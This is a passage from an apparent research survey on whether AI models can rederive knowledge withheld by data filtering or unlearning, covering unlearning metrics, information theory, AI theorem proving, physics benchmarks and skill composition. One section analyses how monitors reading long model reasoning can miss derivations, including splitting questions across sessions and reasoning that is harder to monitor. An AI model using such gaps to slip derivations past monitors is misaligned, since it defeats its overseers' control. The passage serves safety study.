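Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model could infer which fact from its training best explains an observation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then gave the model a conversation in which the assistant's earlier replies were in German and asked for its name. It said Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time, but it had said Pangolin 49 percent of the time without any earlier replies, so the German replies account for only part of that score. It failed to identify the other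 two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed on all three.

A second experiment bears more directly on withheld skills. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with a rising share of words that begin with vowels. A model first trained on the descriptions of the chatbots took four rounds to reach answers in which half the words began with vowels, while a model without that training took all seven. If this holds for useful skills, a model would need less training to relearn a skill when a filter removes worked examples but leaves descriptions. The evidence so far is limited to one strange habit in one model, since the descriptions made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini.

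### Forgetting a fact and everything that implies it

If a model can infer a fact from others, removing only that fact doesn't achieve much. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, say that a model has *deeply unlearned* a fact only if the fact no longer follows from what the model still knows. Let K be the set of facts the model knew at first, U the facts that unlearning removed, and R a set of rules for drawing conclusions. Write Ω(K ∖ U, R) for the remaining facts plus everything that follows from them under the rules. The model has deeply unlearned fact k if

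k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

Suppose a model is meant to forget that Wyatt Ross is the child of Camila Flores. If it still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier, it can infer that Camila is Wyatt's mother. (This inference ignores stepchildren, so in a real family the conclusion would only be likely.) Unlearning the fact about Wyatt's father isn't enough if the model also knows that Xavier's child is Wyatt. Unlearning both that Camila's husband is Xavier and that Xavier's wife is Camila blocks both routes. But if Wyatt has a sister and the model knows that her mother is Camila, it can infer the fact again.

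A *minimal* deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal blocks every route and which contains nothing unnecessary. One target fact can have several such sets. Wu and colleagues score an unlearning method against U*, the minimal set that it came closest to removing completely:

recall = |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

accuracy = |(K ∖ U*) ∖ U| / |K ∖ U*|

Recall is the share of the necessary facts that the method removed, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept. A perfect method would score 1 on both.

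The researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as jobs and birthplaces, and wrote 48 rules about families. They fine-tuned four models on the facts, the largest with 8 billion weights, and tried to make each model forget 55 family relationships, one at a time. None of the four unlearning methods achieved both a recall and an accuracy of 0.8. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which kept 77 percent of the facts it should have kept when recall was at least 0.8. Forgetting only the target fact was easy and did little damage to other facts. Deep unlearning is harder because one target can require the removal of more than ten facts. Most of the unintended damage was to other family relationships, which resemble the target most closely.

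Larger models were about 0.1 more accurate than smaller ones at the same recall. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts are related, so that unlearning one fact also weakens the facts that support it.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that looks for the facts supporting a target fact before unlearning anything. The method questions a model about the target, for instance that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, and collects chains of facts that lead to it, such as that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. It then computes a *minimum cut*, the set of facts that breaks every chain with the lowest total weight, where each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it. The method therefore tends to remove facts that the model is less confident about.

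They tested the method on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books in each of two open-weight models. The table gives the results for negative preference optimization combined with training on retain-domain text. The broken-chain score runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (every chain contains at least one fact the model has lost). The other column gives the share of facts close to the target for which the model's answers stayed the same.

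| Facts unlearned | Qwen3.5-27B: chains broken | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby facts kept | Gemma4-31B: chains broken | Gemma4-31B: nearby facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

Removing every supporting fact also removed most of Gemma's knowledge of facts related to the target. The minimum cut avoided this loss but left many chains intact in Gemma, though it worked much better in Qwen. Both scores come from multiple-choice questions, so they can't show whether the knowledge was removed from the weights.

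The cut can only break chains that the search has found. In Qwen, the average score for broken chains over five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 target facts to 0.73 with 200, and Wang and colleagues think the search may have missed more of the chains for the added targets. A complete search would be easier for family trees than for dangerous knowledge, because a few dozen rules cover most of what follows from facts about parents and siblings, whereas nobody has a list of the rules by which one fact in biology follows from others. Some of the supporting facts would also be ordinary textbook material. A developer who filters the training data has the same difficulty, because the model may need the hints to be useful in biology at all.

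## Deriving withheld knowledge by reasoning

A model may be able to derive a withheld fact by reasoning, even without hints, a manual in its prompt or retraining. This is always possible in principle for some kinds of knowledge, but others can't be derived by reasoning alone, however intelligent the model is.

### What reasoning can supply

A capable model already has the premises that theorems and algorithms follow from, even if its developer withholds the results themselves. Someone who has never seen a method for finding the largest number that divides both 84 and 120 can work one out, and the shift cipher is just as easy to reconstruct.

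Contingent facts, such as the height of a mountain or the year a company opened, are different because they could have been otherwise and someone had to observe them. The boundary is partly practical. Physics presumably determines the melting point of a new alloy, but measuring it may be far easier than calculating it.

*Tacit knowledge* is what people can do but can't fully put into words, such as riding a bicycle. The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi made the term famous. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, and every laboratory that built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one.

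Most practical procedures combine calculation, measurement and practice. A baker can calculate how much flour to use for forty loaves, but has to measure how hot the oven actually gets and learns only by practice when the dough feels right.

### The information bound

Let F be a fact that the developers withheld and D the data they kept. Let A be any procedure that works only on D, including training a model on it and letting the model reason for a year. The *data-processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, is

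I(F; A(D)) ≤ I(F; D)

Here I is mutual information, which Deeb and Roger used to define removal. In words, processing the retained data cannot yield more information about a fact than the data already contains.

The proof takes two lines. Anyone who has both D and A(D) has a certain amount of information about F, and there are two ways to add it up:

I(F; D) + I(F; A(D) | D) = I(F; A(D)) + I(F; D | A(D))

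The vertical bar means "given". The second term on the left is zero, because someone who already has D learns nothing more about F by running A on it. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(F; A(D)) can't exceed I(F; D).

Suppose that F has eight equally likely values. Finding the right one takes three *bits* of information, since each bit halves the number of possibilities. If the retained data rules out six of the values and gives no reason to prefer either of the remaining two, it provides two of the three bits. Even a perfect reasoner would then have to guess between the two values, and would be right half the time.

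Filtering offers the strongest protection when I(F; D) is zero. Even the best model can then only guess, so the protection doesn't weaken as models improve. But developers can't measure I(F; D), because they would have to know everything that anyone could conclude from billions of documents. The model that located Paris from a list of distances shows how much can be inferred from data that seems harmless.

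Levine and colleagues roughly measured how surprising contingent facts are to talkie, a model whose training data stops at 1930. They calculated the model's surprise, in bits per byte of text, for almost 5,000 short descriptions of events from a *New York Times* feature. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, most noticeably for the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. That fits the bound, since old newspapers contain little about which events would happen decades later. But unfamiliar words would also raise the surprise, so the measurement doesn't isolate missing facts.

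### Cost and experiments

The bound does not prevent a system from recovering a withheld theorem. The axioms determine whether the theorem is true, so the retained data already contains all the necessary information, and the only obstacle is the computation needed to derive it.

Deriving withheld knowledge can take an enormous amount of computation. The product of two large prime numbers, for example, determines both primes. In 2020, researchers recovered the two primes behind a 250-digit number, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core, spread over many machines. Multiplying the primes together takes a tiny fraction of a second. Much of internet security depends on numbers a few hundred digits longer, which nobody is publicly known to have factored.

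Searching for a proof takes a lot of computation for a similar reason. If each step offers ten plausible moves and the proof needs thirty steps, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences. A good mathematician avoids almost all of them by recognizing which moves are promising, and a better model does the same. The computation required therefore keeps a derivable fact out of reach only until models become good enough at the search, whereas the information bound holds for any model.

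Experiments remove the information bound, because the model is then no longer working only on D. If E is the result of an experiment, the model can have up to

I(F; D, E) = I(F; D) + I(F; E | D)

and the last term is information that the retained data didn't contain. Reasoning still matters, because it determines how many experiments are necessary. Suppose that there are a thousand equally likely candidates for some missing value. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 tries on average. If reasoning narrows the list to eight, seven tries are always enough, and three are enough if each test can rule out half of the remaining candidates.

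The protection gained by withholding knowledge depends on how hard it is to recover that knowledge by experiment. A model that can run code can find out in seconds what an undocumented program does, so withholding facts about software achieves little against such a model. Experiments on living things or materials need equipment, supplies and days or weeks of waiting.

### Proving theorems that nobody had proved

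Mathematics is the best place to look for current models deriving knowledge, because a computer can check the result and an open problem has no answer for the model to have memorized. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave models 68 conjectures that the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularized. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were still open in August 2026. He picked ones whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

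A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in *Lean*, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access, but it could consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. One of the two concerns any set of n different whole numbers and the primes that divide at least one sum of two numbers in the set. Erdős asked whether the number of these primes must grow faster than the logarithm of n. Astra proved that it must, in 16 hours and for $247.

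Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, and Astra solved three more. One was a question Erdős asked in 1931 about sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. Powers of two always work, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member N can't be much smaller than with powers of two, meaning that N ≥ c · 2ⁿ for some fixed positive constant c. Astra showed that this is false, so for every positive c there is a set with N < c · 2ⁿ.

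All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures, two to five for each, and every one failed. It was much more consistent on the problems it could solve. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom's preliminary reading suggests that it used three distinct arguments. A model repeating something from its training data would be unlikely to produce three.

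These derivations may not contain deep new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. It reports that related techniques then solved other important problems within days. Whether a derivation contains deep new ideas hardly matters for withheld knowledge, because developers who filter out a theorem leave most of the techniques behind, and a model would have to recombine them to recover the theorem.

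### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a much larger set of results from an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts claiming progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), so it claimed progress on roughly one in eleven. That rate isn't comparable with Astra's two in 68, because OpenAI chose its own problems and decided for itself what counted as progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures had a solution by the end of October, many of them from OpenAI's release.

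Independent checking is far from complete. About 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also broke a construction that the other two relied on. It revised fourteen more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, quotes MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority without Lean proofs.

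Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The same model had earlier produced a solution to one case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the written paper and its Lean proof don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper.

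It is also hard to establish that a model derived a result rather than read it somewhere. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had only found solutions already in the literature. After the Navier–Stokes result, two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI also claims that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports Sutherland's advice to treat that claim as unverified until outsiders can run the model. The Erdős benchmark is smaller but provides better evidence on this point, because its organizers ran the model themselves on problems that had no known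 solution.

A theorem that developers withheld should usually be easier than these, since people have already found a proof. But the models in these experiments were trained on nearly all published mathematics, while a filter would remove related results along with the theorem. Talkie, whose training data included nothing about computing, could write only the simplest programs. A better test would remove one field of mathematics from a strong model's training data, ask it for that field's main theorems and record the cost of each. Without such a test, the safest conclusion is that withholding a single theorem or algorithm offers little protection against the strongest models, and we don't know how much more a whole field would add.

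The user also has to know what to ask. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures solving problems, not finding them, and that in much of mathematics finding the right question is harder. This limits rederivation when the withheld item is an idea the user has never heard of. It matters less when the user has a concrete goal, because they can ask the model how to achieve it.

### Rediscovering physical laws

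Physical laws lie between theorems and contingent facts. Nobody can deduce from logic alone that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, but a modest number of measurements can show it. Benchmarks in this area therefore give models data or let them run simulated experiments.

Such tests have to prevent models from recalling the textbook law. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters known laws, for instance by changing how a force depends on distance, to create 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. A model runs simulated experiments under conditions it chooses, then proposes a formula. The best models of the time could discover laws, but their success rate fell sharply as the systems grew more complicated, and a small amount of measurement noise also reduced it. Giving the stronger models a tool for running code sometimes made them do worse, because they settled on a formula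 too early and stopped exploring.

*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find the equation behind a set of data. Many of its 239 problems use unfamiliar versions of scientific equations. The best system found the correct form of the equation 31.5 percent of the time. Both results predate the models that solved open Erdős problems, so they probably understate what is possible now.

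A model can predict measurements accurately without learning the law behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted their positions accurately. They then fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet, and the forces didn't follow Newton's law. The model had learned shortcuts that worked for orbits. A model trained on filtered data could similarly answer questions close to its training data well without having learned the general principle it would need for more distant ones.

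### General relativity from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder version of these tests. According to Levine and colleagues, he asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity on its own, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

Much of what the discovery required was already in print. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and had argued in 1907 that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces during the nineteenth century. The data also contained a check. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts a little with every orbit, and after astronomers had accounted for the pull of the other planets, about 43 arcseconds per century remained unexplained.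 General relativity gives an extra shift per orbit of

Δφ = 6πGM / (c² · a · (1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a half the long axis of the orbit and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 2.08 × 10⁻⁴ radians, or 43 arcseconds. A model that arrived at the theory could have confirmed this on paper.

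But the evidence available in 1911 left room for other explanations. Some astronomers thought that unseen dust near the Sun caused the shift in Mercury's orbit. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström soon proposed a simpler relativistic theory of gravity that was mathematically consistent but got Mercury wrong. Choosing between such theories meant weighing Mercury's motion and the elegance of the equations against other explanations, and much of the scientific world accepted general relativity only after measurements of starlight during an eclipse in 1919. In terms of the information bound, the texts of 1911 held a good deal of information about gravity, perhaps enough to make general relativity the best guess but not to establish it.

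The bending of starlight would make a good test question. In 1911 Einstein calculated that light grazing the Sun bends by 0.83 arcseconds, and his finished theory doubled this to about 1.7. A vintage model that repeated its sources would give the smaller number, so one that gave the larger number would have either worked out the theory or seen a document from after 1915. Leakage would be hard to rule out, since talkie's date filter let through New Deal laws.

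Levine and colleagues suggest similar tests with later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, but they don't report that talkie has reinvented any of them. The closest attempt at the relativity question is Machina Mirabilis, a project in which Michael Hla trained a small model on text from before 1900 and prompted it with the results of famous experiments. It sometimes produced a relevant idea, for example that light comes in definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla himself judged the model too small for real reasoning. Stating such ideas also falls far short of deriving a theory that predicts the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the shift of Mercury's orbit, and Hla had already done part of the work by choosing the decisive experiments for the prompt.

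The test requires a model that is both vintage and strong, and none exists yet. Even the ChatGPT-level model that Levine and colleagues hope to train would be far weaker than the models that solve Erdős problems. We could therefore learn little from its failure about what a modern model could rederive after its developers removed one subject.

### The Nth Country Experiment

People have tried something similar with a withheld subject that was actually dangerous. In 1964 the laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two that designed American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country without access to secret information could design a nuclear weapon. It chose young physicists with recent doctorates and no experience of weapons work, gave them no classified documents and asked them for a credible design. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work,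 and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn.

They worked from the open literature. When they needed an experimental result, they described the experiment in writing, and the laboratory's weapons experts told them what the outcome would have been. They finished in 1967, after roughly three person-years of work. The experts concluded that the design would probably have worked.

The outcome is the best human evidence that capable people can rederive a withheld design, but the physicists had help that a model reasoning alone would lack. People with access to the secret knowledge answered their experimental questions. Each answer could add information missing from the open literature, so the information bound for the open literature alone didn't apply to the physicists. They also knew from the start that a working design existed, though users of a filtered model would often know that too.

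Nobody built the device, so the experiment didn't test the practical skills that building one requires. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that those skills matter a great deal. The weapons designers they interviewed described their work as depending on judgment that takes years to learn alongside experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi also note that the Soviet Union took about four years after the first American test to explode a bomb, although spies had passed it detailed information about the American design. They argue that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, part of the knowledge would disappear even with every document intact, which would partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

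Missing tacit knowledge doesn't fully explain the delays in those national programs, which had to build whole industries to produce the necessary materials. That would have taken years even for people with perfect skill. The designers' testimony is more direct evidence, but the designers have an interest in presenting their craft as hard to replace. The two studies are compatible in any case. The Nth Country physicists showed that good scientists with some experimental feedback can derive a design on paper, while MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument concerns the difficulty of turning such a design into a reliable device.

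For AI models, this means that rederivation is most dangerous when the product is text or code, such as a proof, a program or a plan. When the product is physical, a model may rederive the instructions but still leave the user with the practical problems faced by laboratories that tried to copy the laser. Those problems are smaller for a user who can describe each failure to the model and ask what to change. A randomized laboratory trial with novices is a more direct test of how much this helps.

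### Whether long reasoning gives a model away

Rathi and Radford answer the worry about more capable models by arguing that monitors can notice long written reasoning. The same argument applies to rederivation, though they ran no experiment on it. The mathematics results do support the premise that derivation takes a lot of writing. Astra's two solutions in the main Erdős run took 15 and 16 hours and cost $218 and $247, whereas a model that knew the proofs could presumably have written them out for much less. Even a failed attempt would leave a long record.

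A long record helps a monitor if it gives many independent chances to notice. If the monitor has a probability q of flagging each passage of suspicious reasoning, the chance that it misses all n passages is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1 percent and the model writes 300 passages, it would escape notice only 5 percent of the time. But harmless users also ask for long reasoning. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless passage in a thousand, it will flag 26 percent of harmless sessions of the same length. The company would have to judge each session as a whole and choose a threshold that still catches the dangerous ones.

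The passages also don't give the monitor independent chances to catch the derivation. If it misses one step because the reasoning is abstract, it will probably miss the next for the same reason. The derivation of a dangerous fact might look like ordinary chemistry or statistics until the last line. A user could also split the questions across sessions, so that no session contains the whole argument, and do the final step by hand.

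The argument also assumes that a model's written reasoning shows what the model is doing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. This weakens Rathi and Radford's reply where it matters most, because Astra is the model that solved the Erdős problems. If models do more of the work without writing it down, or write it in a form that monitors can't follow, monitors get less warning from a long derivation than its length suggests.

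A model is still easier to catch when it has to derive an answer than when it learned the answer in training. That advantage will shrink as prices fall, because a derivation that costs 250 dollars today may soon be short and cheap enough to look like an ordinary request.

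## How models combine skills they already have

Some dangerous tasks require only several ordinary skills used together, with no missing fact or theorem. A training-data filter has nothing to remove for these tasks, because each skill is harmless alone and developers want the model to have it. Whether a model can do them then depends on how well it can combine skills in ways it has never practised.

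### What counts as a combination

A *primitive skill* is an ability that researchers treat as a single unit, such as adding two numbers or inserting an item into a list. Composing skills usually means feeding the result of one into another. For example, if g turns a letter into a number and f subtracts three, then f(g(x)) does the first two steps of decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by three.

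*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents each task as a *dependency graph*. Each use of a skill is a point, and an arrow joins two points if the later step needs the earlier result. The *depth* of a task is the number of points on the longest path along the arrows. For example, a model might start with the list [1, 2, 3] and have to insert 4 at position 2, delete position 0, then insert 5 at position 1, counting positions from 0. The list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3]. This is a chain of depth three, and a mistake at any step carries through to every later step. A graph can also branch and merge, as when someone adds up two pages of a bill separately and then adds the totals.

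A *held-out combination* is one that researchers leave out of training while keeping all of its parts. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, define the condition with three sets: the combinations C, the primitives P and the rules R for joining primitives. A fair test requires

C_train ∩ C_test = ∅, P_test ⊆ P_train, R_test ⊆ R_train

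The training data includes every primitive and every rule, but none of the test combinations. For example, a model might train on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left", and then be tested on "jump twice and turn left".

### Too many combinations to train on or remove

Fifty skills can be combined into 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and more than two million sets of five. Developers can't train a model on every combination, so a model that is useful for varied work must handle some it wasn't trained on.

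Removing a combination of skills is no easier. If a filter deleted every text that uses two particular skills together, the model would still learn each skill from other texts and might then combine them. To be sure of blocking one pair among fifty skills, developers would have to remove one of the two skills entirely, which would also remove the 48 other pairs that include it.

Larger models may also combine more skills at once. Under a theory Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal proposed in 2023, as *Skill Neologisms* (2026) summarizes it, a model with ten times as many weights can combine 2k skills as competently as the smaller model combines k. If a small model can manage pairs, a model ten times larger can manage sets of four, and fifty skills can form 230,300 such sets. The theory assumes that the skills behind a piece of text combine at random, which real skills don't, so the figure is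 a rough guide at best.

### SCAN, Skill-Mix and "Faith and Fate"

In SCAN, a benchmark Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, a network translates commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into a sequence of actions, JUMP JUMP LTURN. The networks of the time did well on commands like those in training but failed on new combinations of the same words, and many researchers concluded that neural networks don't learn rules in the systematic way people do.

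Later results weakened that conclusion but did not overturn it. Fu and Liu fine-tuned two open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion weights on SCAN, and the models got 69 and 78 percent right on held-out combinations involving "turn left". When the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training, the scores were only 12 and 18 percent. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues had already done far better by prompting a model to split each command into smaller ones and solve them in turn. That model got at least 99 percent right, including on the longer sequences. Much of the failure on SCAN therefore came from having to produce the whole answer at once.

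Skill-Mix, from 2023, offered contrary evidence. It asks a model to write a few sentences on a given topic that display several randomly chosen language skills, such as a metaphor and a particular logical fallacy. There are too many possible combinations for a model to have seen most of them in training, so Skill-Mix presents strong performance as evidence that the best models do more than repeat their data. But writing a paragraph that contains a metaphor and a fallacy is different from working through ten steps that each depend on earlier ones. He and colleagues class Skill-Mix as a test of language composition and say that composition in reasoning is less well understood.

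"Faith and Fate", by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, also from 2023, tested models on reasoning problems such as long multiplication. The researchers represented each problem as a graph of small calculations and found that accuracy fell as the graphs grew. They argued that the models were matching pieces of solutions they had seen rather than carrying out a procedure. Small models still become less accurate as problems grow, but this no longer limits what a system of models can do, because software can now break a long task into short steps and check each one.

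### Arithmetic patterns left out of reinforcement learning

Recent experiments focus on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model instead learns to predict correct answers that someone else wrote. Companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, so it matters whether practicing some problems also helps models recover combinations of skills they didn't practice.

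Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tested this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* with Countdown, a number puzzle. The model gets a few numbers and must reach a target using each number once. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one answer is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Replacing the numbers with letters gives a pattern, here A × B × C + D. After merging patterns that are the same calculation, Park and colleagues counted 18 patterns for three numbers, 96 for four and 558 for five.

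They removed the pattern A/B + C from training, along with 14 related four-number patterns. Six of these contain A/B + C directly, and the other eight become it after one calculation. For instance, A/(B + C) + D becomes A/B + C after adding B and C. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on the remaining patterns. For every pattern, the model made 1,024 attempts at each of ten test puzzles. The table shows how often it correctly used some of the held-out patterns on the puzzles that required them, with shares calculated from these counts.

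| Held-out pattern | Correct uses before training | Correct uses after training | Share of 10,240 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B + C/D | 24 | 7,159 | 70% |
| A × B + C/D | 32 | 6,570 | 64% |
| A/B + C | 127 | 5,631 | 55% |
| A − B/C − D | 27 | 5,078 | 50% |
| A × B/C + D | 49 | 1,317 | 13% |
| A/(B/C + D) | 0 | 438 | 4% |
| (A − B)/C + D | 107 | 269 | 3% |
| (A/B + C)/D | 0 | 21 | 0.2% |

Correct uses of every held-out pattern increased, but the recovery was very uneven. Correct uses rose above 10 percent of attempts for seven of the 15 patterns and stayed below that for the other eight. After training, the model wrote (A − B)/C + D 6,358 times across the whole test, but only 269 of these were correct answers to puzzles that called for it. A low count isn't always a failure, because some puzzles can probably be solved with another pattern.

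The model's pretraining text surely included sums of the form A/B + C. Even before reinforcement learning, the model wrote every held-out pattern, though almost never when that pattern would solve the puzzle. Park and colleagues think the model learned when to apply the patterns. The experiment therefore shows that practising related combinations can make a weak skill usable. It doesn't show that a model can build a combination that was also missing from pretraining, which is what filtering is meant to ensure.

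Park and colleagues trained models on a random half of the patterns. More than 95 percent of all patterns then appeared in the models' answers, and the models solved nearly 70 percent of four-number puzzles on average. Models trained on every three- and four-number pattern could also solve some larger puzzles. The 1.5-billion-weight model found a correct answer within 32 attempts for 68 percent of five-number puzzles and 41 percent of six-number ones. Its average accuracy on a single attempt was 36 percent and 10 percent, respectively.

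### Patterns that require planning ahead

Park and colleagues found that the shape of a calculation affected its difficulty even when the number of steps stayed the same. Balanced patterns, such as A/B + C/D, split the work into two equal parts and were the easiest. The hardest tended to be "right-heavy" patterns, in which the long part comes last. In 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24, for example, the model writes "8 ÷" before the bracket that makes the division useful. The researchers named this difficulty the *lookahead bottleneck*.

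In four-number puzzles whose final operation was division, the 1.5-billion-weight model's answers were correct 88 percent of the time in balanced patterns, 77 percent when the long part came first and 61 percent when it came last. For the 7-billion-weight model, the figures were 91, 83 and 80 percent, so the gap between putting the long part first and putting it last shrank from 16 points to three.

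To check their explanation, they had a model write formulas with the operation first, as in div(add(1, 2), 3). This notation requires planning ahead for every formula, and the gap between left-heavy and right-heavy patterns mostly disappeared. But the supervised models now learned right-heavy four-number patterns before left-heavy ones, reversing the earlier order. The bottleneck therefore depends on the notation and the training method, so Park and colleagues overstate it when they call it a fundamental barrier. The bottleneck also doesn't explain which held-out patterns returned. The right-heavy A − B/C − D recovered to 50 percent, perhaps because it can be written from left to right without brackets, while the left-heavy (A/B + C)/D hardly recovered.

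Park and colleagues looked for the same effect in a model that writes mathematical proofs. In the model's supervised training data, 35 percent of the proofs that split into two parts were right-heavy. After reinforcement learning, the share was 29 percent on similar problems and 13 percent on new ones. The researchers couldn't test the model from before reinforcement learning, so they used the training data as a substitute.

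### Practising the parts and practising combinations

In Countdown, the model practised many combinations and skipped a few. A study by He and colleagues tested a harder case, in which a model practises only single skills. The tasks covered five ways of organizing data, including lists and search trees, and a program could check every answer. One copy of a model trained on single operations, such as one insertion, and another trained for the same number of steps on sequences of operations. The researchers then tested both on problems up to three times larger than those in training.

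Training on single operations hardly helped with sequences, while training on sequences helped with them a great deal and improved single operations as much, or nearly as much, as practising those directly. The gap was wider when a sequence mixed insertions and deletions, and widest for tasks whose graphs branch and merge. On those tasks, the model trained on single operations was nearly perfect on each operation but soon fell close to zero on whole tasks as problems grew. The model trained on whole tasks did much better, though it also got worse quickly. When new tasks required skills that neither model had practised, training on sequences helped only modestly. He and colleagues found the same imbalance in a small trial with software tools, where a model that practised requests needing one tool call did poorly on requests needing several.

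*OMEGA* (2025), a set of math problems, gave a similar result. Models trained with reinforcement learning on two separate math skills often scored above 69 percent on each but almost always failed on problems that needed both. They combined skills better when the two were conceptually close. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two others, and the models also improved on problems made by joining three, which they had never practised.

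Reinforcement learning has the most trouble teaching a model to combine skills when the model can't yet combine them at all. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, used arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10 and the count starts again at 0 after 10. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-weight model on supervised examples of single problems and of two problems joined together, and a second copy on single problems only. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. The first improved substantially, but the second didn't improve at all, even though it had all the individual skills.

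In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that models acquire genuinely new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. Their evidence comes from a task in which a model predicts the result of transforming a string of letters. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that their own results are in tension with this claim.

A likely explanation of the difference is how often the model succeeds by chance at the start. In the method that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, the model writes eight answers to each problem, and training reinforces an answer according to

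A = r − μ

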